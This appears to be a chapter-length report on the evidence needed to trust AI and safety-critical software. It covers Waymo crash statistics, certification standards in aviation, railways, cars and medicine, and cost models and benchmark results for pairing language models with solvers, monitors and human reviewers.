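### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of streets in the same areas:

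| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, and human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. Because police never hear of many minor crashes, the company raised the human injury rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It made no such correction for serious injuries.

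This is a company's analysis of its own product, but independent researchers found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge from written accounts which crashes were of that second kind. In Austin, where there were few data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

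Deaths are much rarer than injuries. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to match or beat American drivers, who had 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles for injuries | Miles for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur | 3.9 million | 275 million |
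| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower | 161 million | 11 billion |

The top row uses the rule of three again, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. For injuries, Waymo has passed both distances, and its advantage is far larger than 20%. For deaths, it has just about reached the shorter distance. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. If there had been none, that would be barely significant evidence of a lower rate, and even one death would leave it unclear whether the rate was lower. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths.

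The 95% drop in serious injuries and deaths combined makes a drop in deaths likely but doesn't measure it, because a car could in principle have fewer serious crashes with a larger share of them fatal. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, about 600 million miles would probably be enough to show that their death rate is below the national one.

In January 2026, the journalist Zipper argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open, and that there were better ways to reduce crashes. The institute's study, published in July, makes that doubt hard to sustain for injuries in the cities it covered. The doubt is still reasonable for deaths and for driving elsewhere. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities have hardly any snow. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that every claim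 of dependability be explicit, since no system is dependable in all respects. "Fewer injury crashes on surface streets in five American cities" is such a claim, and the evidence for it is strong.

### Why people are the standard of comparison

The alternative to a robotaxi or to AI in screening is people who also make mistakes, as it was with the dose calculator on a phone. After the July study, the Governors Highway Safety Association wrote in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

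The comparison is also practical because people err often enough to measure. Human readers missed about a quarter of the cancers in the Swedish trial, so about 53,000 women in each group were enough for the comparison. Existing aviation systems fail so rarely that no trial could show whether a new one is worse. If a learned controller raised the rate of catastrophic failures from one in a billion hours to one in ten million, the expected wait for a single failure would still be more than a thousand years of continuous running.

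A good average also has to hold in the future. Waymo combines results from many versions of its software and uses other methods to decide whether to release a new one. A new version is partly a new program, and a faulty update could reach every car at once, whereas a drowsy driver endangers only the people nearby. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Miles driven with earlier versions are still evidence about the company's methods, but they count for less after a large change.

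An average can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. Waymo's figures are reassuring on this point, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

### Aircraft software

Since nobody can test software for 340,000 years, DO-178C specifies the work developers must do. Its assurance levels tie the required evidence to the harm a failure could cause. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives and level D only 26, while level E, for software that can't affect safety, has none. At level A, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and someone other than the author often has to check the work. If the code sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

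None of the objectives is a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the reason given in an earlier version of the standard, which was that methods for estimating such rates did not deserve enough confidence. They objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not show it. Compliance gives good reason to expect few bugs, but it doesn't measure whether the failure rate is as low as one in a billion.

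A supplement called DO-333, published with DO-178C in 2011, allows but does not require a developer to use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. A developer who does so must justify the method and its assumptions, and must still run tests on the actual hardware. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for the A380.

Neural networks fit badly into this scheme because nobody can trace individual weights to requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore been developing separate guidance. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but excludes systems that keep learning in service. Developers have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data cover them, and estimate how well its performance generalizes to new data. EASA treats formal methods as one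 way to show that a network's output is stable, so proofs like those about collision-avoidance networks could form part of the evidence.

### Industrial plants and railways

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At the highest, level 4, a system in continuous operation may have at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Confirming that rate would take 34,000 years of failure-free running. For software at this level, the 2010 edition highly recommends both formal proof and statistical testing, and a developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to explain why. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability with statistical tests.

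Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard didn't agree on what following the methods for a given level shows about the failure rate. The 2010 edition also contains very little guidance on learned components, apart from advice against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

Railways have gone furthest in using proof. The European standard EN 50128 highly recommended formal methods for the two highest levels, and engineers had used them on a large scale well before its 2011 edition. Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport wrote the line's safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers turn an abstract specification into a program through a series of proved refinements, like those for seL4. The models had about 115,000 lines and required nearly 28,000 proofs. Software then translated the models into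 86,000 lines of Ada code.

The engineers dropped the tests of individual modules but still tested the whole system and the trains. The developers reported that no bug was found in the proved software during these tests or the first years of operation. The task suited proof well because the software decides when trains may move, brake and open their doors, and engineers can state the safety rules in terms of positions and speeds. A railway also keeps most people and vehicles off its tracks, whereas a car has to recognize them.

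### Cars

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, recommends formal verification of software at its higher levels but doesn't require it. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It calls for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough for its purpose. Manufacturers have to state what the component must do and under which conditions, show that the training and test data are suitable, and watch for problems once the cars are on the road. The specification sets no general failure rate for AI and doesn't require a proof.

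Waymo describes a similar approach. Before each release, it checks the software against its acceptance criteria, and its safety case sets out the reasons and test results for believing that no unreasonable risk remains.

### Medical devices

Regulators of medical AI rely mainly on statistical evidence. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are about as safe and effective as a device already on sale. For software that analyzes scans, the evidence is typically its accuracy on images not used to train it, sometimes with a study of how well doctors perform when using it. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new review each time it retrains the model as planned.

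In the European Union, the evidence required for medical software depends on the possible harm. Software whose mistakes could lead to death or irreversible damage belongs to the highest class, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for data quality, human oversight and accuracy in most such devices. Manufacturers must state the accuracy they achieved, but the Act sets no minimum. The Act's requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

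None of these rules for aircraft, trains, cars or medical devices makes formal proof compulsory in all cases. The clearest requirement comes from computer security. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, requires formal proofs connecting the specification to the high-level design, but not to the finished code.

Some software, by contrast, needs neither a proof nor a trial. US law exempts certain programs that advise doctors, provided they don't analyse images and the doctor can review the reasons for the advice. In both the US and Europe, the medical device rules depend largely on the purpose the manufacturer states. A chatbot offered for general use, with no medical claims, can usually answer a parent's question about an acetaminophen dose even if no regulator has seen its error rate.

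## Which tasks to give to a model, a calculator or a checker

A parent who asks a chatbot about a dose has to decide alone whether to trust the reply. Hospitals, banks and software companies have to decide the same thing about thousands of answers a day. A tempting rule is that every answer must pass a formal check if a mistake could be dangerous. Set out in full, the argument for requiring a checker has five premises:

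1. An error in this task would do serious harm.
2. Nobody has shown that the model's error rate is low enough for harm of that size.
3. People can describe the harm in a specification that a program can test.
4. Checking leaves less risk than not checking.
5. The cost and delay of checking are acceptable.

If all five are true, the answer should go through a checker before anyone acts on it. High stakes establish only the first.

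### Objections to the premises

An error does less harm if someone can catch or reverse it. A hospital pharmacist may catch a tenfold overdose before it reaches the patient, and a bank can reverse a mistaken payment. Withholding an answer can also do harm, for instance to a parent who can't reach a doctor at night. Choosing a tool therefore means weighing the harm that other safeguards don't prevent against the harm of having no answer.

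One objection to requiring a demonstrated error rate is that the requirement may be impossible to meet. By the rule of three, a test can need tens of thousands of cases, and the developer may replace the model before anyone has graded them. Few of the people who now do the work have passed such a test. The objection is good where errors would do moderate harm, because a few hundred cases may be enough to compare the model fairly with people. It is poor for flight controls, because the existing systems are far more reliable than any person.

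People also tend to specify the harms that are easy to write down. `dose_le_limit`, for example, allows any overdose of up to 1,000 mg. An incomplete specification is useful as long as everyone who relies on it knows what it leaves out, but a label such as "verified" makes them less likely to know.

Whether checking reduces risk depends on the check. *Can You Check That?* (2026) describes a system for managing computer networks in which a local model answers first and GPT-5.5 takes over if the answer fails an automatic check. Among answers that passed the check, none were wrong when the task was to find contradictory instructions, 5.6% were wrong when it was to translate an administrator's request into a network policy, and 28–30% were wrong when it was to parse log files. If staff stop reading the logs because the parsed results passed the check, they may be worse off than with no check.

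The cost and delay of checking can also outweigh its benefit. A bystander at a cardiac arrest, for example, can't wait for an expert to review the instructions. Staff may also start to ignore a checker that rejects many correct answers.

| Task | Why the argument fails | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a film | A mistake does no real harm | Use the model alone |
| Helping radiologists with mammograms, as in the Swedish trial | The trial compared the system with standard practice | Keep measuring its results |
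| Diagnosing a rare disease from a scan | Nobody can define the right answer formally | Run trials and involve a specialist |
| Parsing logs | The available check passes too many wrong answers | Find a better check or a better model |
| Guiding a bystander through chest compressions | Waiting is more dangerous than a rare error | Use instructions that doctors approved beforehand |

Lives are at stake in three of these tasks, but none of them needs a formal check of each answer. A model may still need supervision to do them. If nobody can specify the right answer and no trial has measured the errors, people may have to keep doing the task themselves.

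### What a check costs and what it saves

A calculation can show whether a check is worth its cost. Let $e$ be the model's error rate and $L$ the loss from an error that nobody catches. Without a check, the expected loss, meaning the average over many answers, is $eL$ per answer. With a check, it is

$$c + efL + \bigl(e(1-f)+(1-e)r\bigr)d$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the check, $f$ is its false acceptance rate, $r$ is the share of right answers it rejects, and $d$ is the cost of having a person handle a rejected answer.

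Suppose the check costs $1, accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and each rejected answer costs $40 in somebody's time. These figures are invented.

| Model's error rate | Loss from one error | Expected loss without the check | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $1.00 | $5.39 |
| 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $500.00 | $30.34 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5.00 | $5.25 |

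In the last row, the model is so reliable that the check costs slightly more than it saves, mainly because people spend time on right answers that the check rejected. But this assumes that the error rate is one in 10,000. If there is a 1% chance that it is one in 100, the expected loss nearly doubles to $9.95 without the check but rises only to $5.50 with it, so even this small doubt about the model justifies checking.

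Averages are a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1,000, but a company can't treat the two alike if losing $1 billion would bankrupt it. Aviation regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure for a similar reason.

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) calculated the cost of errors and missing answers for 100 invented tax cases under a simplified version of US law. A model either worked out the tax directly or translated the law and the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver ran the program. A program that failed to run counted as no answer and cost $270, the average American's expense for filing taxes. If the answer was too high, the cost was the full excess. Understating the tax by more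 than $5,000 or 10%, whichever was larger, cost 20% of the shortfall, and smaller understatements cost nothing.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 with solver | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 with solver | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 with solver, law coded by hand | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
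| GPT-4.1, answers only if the direct and solver results agree, law coded by hand | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 9 | 91 | 0 | $1,066 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with solver | 1 | 43 | 56 | $252,028 |

GPT-5 got fewer cases right with the solver but cost less than half as much, because its errors were fewer and smaller. GPT-4.1's cautious arrangement made no errors but cost nine times as much as the best system, whose nine errors cost only about $25 each. The cautious arrangement would have been cheaper if those errors had cost more than about $1,440 each.

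The solver made Llama's results far worse. Telling everyone that they owed nothing would have cost only $16,227 per case, so the average cost of $252,028 must come from absurdly large tax bills. The solver ran whatever program it received, and a rule that nobody's income tax can exceed their income would probably have stopped the worst of these bills. These models are more than a year old, and the averages are very uncertain because a few large errors dominate them.

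### A model that uses a solver

The tax system is one way of combining a model with an exact procedure. The model translates a request into a formal problem, a solver or calculator solves it, and the model puts the result into words. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI Agents* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. The model's first translation for the solver z3 included the days when each person was free but didn't rule out the other days, so z3 could have answered Thursday, when only Alex is free, instead of the correct answer, Tuesday.

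In this design, the model still handles the translation and the final wording statistically, but the gain can be large. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) tested a model on questions about company accounts. The model got 52.4% right when it only retrieved documents and answered, and 94.7% with a calculator, Python, web search and a set of accounting rules. The rules contributed 4.3 points of the gain. Although the V in the system's name stands for "Verified", its formal rules are only text in the model's prompt, and no solver tests the answers against them.

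### A monitor that can overrule the controller

In another design, a simple program watches a complex one and takes over when necessary. For the braking car, it would work like this:

1. A neural network proposes how hard to accelerate or brake.
2. The monitor works out whether the car could still stop in time if it followed the proposal until the next check.
3. If so, the monitor lets the proposal through. If not, it brakes fully.

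On a dry road, a car with a top speed of 20 m/s needs at most 33.1 m to stop. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car travels at most 2 m between checks, so the monitor has to apply the brakes when a stationary obstacle is 35.1 m away. An engineer can prove that the car will then stop in time whatever the network proposes, so nobody needs to verify the network. The proof still depends on the sensors detecting the obstacle and on the road's friction, which are both statistical matters.

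Developers use the same design for software agents. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model translates an agent's written instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules, and a separate program applies the rules to what the agent tries to do. Ordinary software rejects rules that contradict each other or have no effect. But another language model checks whether the rules mean the same as the instructions, so that check is still statistical.

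### A person who signs off

The most familiar safeguard is a person who reads the model's draft and approves or rejects it. Its reliability is statistical, because it depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes. The reviewer's signature establishes who is responsible but doesn't make the review more accurate.

Reviewers' accuracy can depend heavily on what they are shown. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the rules that determine who may use which files and services in a company's cloud account. They found that language models explain these rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Their tool derives an exact description of the requests a rule allows, then has a model simplify it. If the simplified version strays too far from the exact one, the tool shows the exact one instead. When people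 reviewed changes to the rules in a test, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A model's answer can also go through a second translation, into logic, so that a solver can test it against written rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, sells this as Automated Reasoning checks. An airline, for example, can upload its refund policy and have the service test what its chatbot tells passengers. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how the service extracts the rules:

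1. Software splits the document into passages.
2. A language model picks out the statements that it can formalize and turns them into variables and logical rules. "The admission fee in the low season is 75% of the regular admission fee" becomes a rule that if `isLowSeason` is true, `admissionFee` equals 0.75 times `baseFee`.
3. Software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules.
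4. If the customer wishes, its experts read the rules in structured English, correct them and try them on test questions.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion in three separate calls. If the translations differ in meaning, the service normally reports the answer as ambiguous. If they agree, a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules, and the service reports the answer as valid only if it does.

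In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to visit a park in the low season. Admission costs $35.75 with the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, but the park also sells a dollar of credit for 60 cents. A senior who buys $15 of credit pays only $35.34 in total, even though using credit reduces the discount to 25%. The solver found this case, while two Claude models that judged the chatbot's answer accepted it as correct.

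AWS launched the service for general use in August 2025 with a claim of "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It still advertised up to 99% accuracy in June 2026, in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest figure in the paper comes from a test with 1,689 decisions:

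| Verdict | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 169 | 10 |
| Anything else | 962 | 548 |

An and colleagues define "soundness" as one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions. The service made ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. The service's other results could easily be quite different from what a reader of the advertisement would expect. Of the 179 answers it called valid, 5.6% were wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the right answers, and 42.4% of all its verdicts were correct.

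The approval rate is deliberately low because a wrong promise to a customer does more harm than passing a question to a person. However, three model judges that had to agree approved more than twice as many right answers, and the share of their approvals that were wrong, 7.6%, was not much higher.

The test used rules that no expert had corrected. An and colleagues then spent several hours correcting the rules extracted from Ryanair's refund policy. One rule denied refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, although the policy makes an exception for passengers denied boarding. On 62 test answers, the corrections reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of right answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. All 20 approvals after the corrections were right, but a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of about 14%.

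A chatbot can revise a rejected answer using the solver's feedback. On real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Each round also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, but wrong answers seem to pass less often than with model judges. After up to ten rounds on 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer, the service had approved one answer and the three judges had approved nine.

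The policy and the answer are both still translated statistically, though newer models probably make fewer mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found errors in 0.5% of the mathematical statements that GPT-6 Astra had translated into valid Lean code and in 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's, but the true rates may be higher. The service also can't test what the rules leave out. AWS warns in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that the service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service returns a verdict but doesn't block anything, so the customer has to decide what happens to a rejected answer.

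All of these figures come from Amazon, which has not released its version of the test questions. No independent evaluation of the service appears to have been published.

### Clinical safety rules

Some clinical decisions already have the form of explicit rules, so a solver can check them without translating a chatbot's prose. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a June preprint from researchers at the health-care company Waymark, introduces 832 small rule sets, each with a safety property, such as never recommending two drugs that a patient must not take together. The rules violated the property in 612 cases. A program established this independently by trying every possible input or exploring every state the rules could reach.

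| Method | Violations found, of 612 | False alarms, of 220 | Seconds per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SMT solver z3 | 612 | 0 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 |

Three physicians also examined 30 of the rule sets. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations. The physicians and the random tests did worst where many conditions had to coincide or where the fault appeared only after a particular series of visits. In one example, a faulty rule marked a patient's unmet social need as closed after several visits, although nobody had dealt with it.

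GPT-5.5's perfect score seriously challenges the idea that only a formal method is adequate. By the rule of three, its miss rate on such cases is probably below 0.5%. The preprint stresses that the solver gives a different kind of evidence, a proof for every input. More practically, the solver is about 2,000 times faster, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to testing, since good engineers also test boundary cases and unusual sequences. For rule sets this small, trying every input gives the same guarantee as a solver. An early version of the solver program reported some timeouts as proofs of safety, until the researchers noticed.

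They also encoded three published guidelines. One covers which young babies with a fever doctors may send home. The solver proved that a faithful version is safe for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results. In a version that left out one blood-cell count, it found that the rules could wrongly discharge a 22-day-old. A physician chose the safety properties, and the proofs don't show that these are the right properties or that a nurse enters the right blood count.

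### Six tasks, part by part

Few jobs belong entirely to one method. The following table divides six of them.

| Task | Model | Exact calculation or solver | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dosing | Estimates the carbohydrate in a meal | Applies the dose formula and upper limits | Confirms the estimate |
| Cloud permissions | Drafts the rules | Finds every request they allow | Decides who needs access |
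| Tax return | Asks for missing facts | Fills in the form | Settles unclear points of law |
| Contract review | Finds and interprets clauses | Applies the company's requirements | Negotiates exceptions |
| Reading a scan | Marks suspicious areas | Confirms the patient's identity and measures distances | Makes the diagnosis |
| Change to flight software | Drafts the code and the proof | Checks the proof | Approves the requirement and tests the aircraft |

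**Insulin.** Dose calculators for people with diabetes typically use a formula like this:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{\text{grams per unit}} + \frac{\text{glucose}-\text{target}}{\text{fall per unit}} - \text{insulin still active}$$

Suppose someone is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g. Their blood glucose is 200 mg/dL, their target is 100, each unit lowers glucose by 50, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. The dose is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. If a model estimates 90 g from a photo of the meal, the formula gives 10 units. The three extra units would lower glucose by another 150 mg/dL, which could be fatal. A limit of 15 units per dose would not prevent this. A pump can stop delivering insulin when a sensor shows glucose falling, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The user should therefore see the carbohydrate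 estimate as well as the dose before confirming.

Cloud permissions are the clearest case for requiring a checker. A leak can be very expensive. A rule such as "nobody outside the company can read the payroll files" has an exact meaning once the company has listed its staff, and a solver can test the rule against every possible request. People still have to decide whether contractors belong on the list.

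**A tax return.** *TaxCalcBench* (July 2025) reported that leading models got fewer than a third of simple federal returns right. Models have improved a lot since then. In DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a Columbia University benchmark with 55 invented taxpayers, models had to notice which facts were missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for them. Claude Opus 5.5 got every important field right in 64.0% of returns, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy per field, 91.9%.

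The correct returns came from 3,142 executable rules, each of which an accountant had compared with its official source. This suggests that it is better for the model to collect the facts and the rules to calculate the return than for the model to fill in the form. The law remains difficult for models. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) gave 18 models a calculator and research tools for corporate tax questions. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.64% with partial credit, but only 49.22% of its answers met every requirement. Nearly all the models did best on calculations, where the top score was 87.97%. No model exceeded 74% on filings or on deciding which rules and rulings applied. A language model did the grading, so these figures contain some error. Since most tax mistakes can be corrected with money, an expected-loss calculation is a reasonable way to decide how much to spend on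 checking.

**Contract review.** *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested whether contracts such as confidentiality agreements met a company's written requirements. A model was right 76.1% of the time when it read the original requirements and 84.4% when it read more explicit versions. When a symbolic program made the final decision from explicit conditions, accuracy rose to 93.4%, and 97.0% of the decisions were the same in all ten runs. These figures make every method look better than it is, because most clauses complied and a program that always answered "compliant" would also score well. A model or a lawyer still has to judge whether "reasonable efforts" in a particular contract satisfies a condition, because the symbolic program can't.

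The company's requirements also need a faithful translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett extend back-translation for two Texas legal codes by formalizing the back-translated English and testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A mistranslated clause will still pass this test if the model makes the same error both times.

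**Reading a scan.** Software can confirm that the image belongs to the right patient, calculate the size of a growth and look up when a guideline recommends the next scan, but it can't establish in these ways whether a shadow is a tumour. The best evidence that a system judges tumours reliably is a trial like the Swedish one, followed by regular measurement of missed cancers in each hospital that uses the system.

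A language model's opinion that a change to flight software is safe is weak evidence. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents tend to call faulty C functions safe even when they can search the whole program. In the paper's method, a model selects the relevant facts and Lean checks whether a safeguard covers every risky operation. For one kind of memory error, this raised the share of faults found from 21% to 41%, but still missed most of them. The method looks at one function at a time and often lacks the context it needs.

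Flight software calls for a proof that the code meets its requirements, and the proof can address a specific change. Suppose an alarm sounds when a plane is below 500 feet with its wheels up, and engineers have a model edit the code to raise that threshold to 800 feet. A solver can prove that the software behaves as before below 500 feet and at 800 feet or above. Engineers still need flight data and pilots to determine whether 800 feet is the right altitude.
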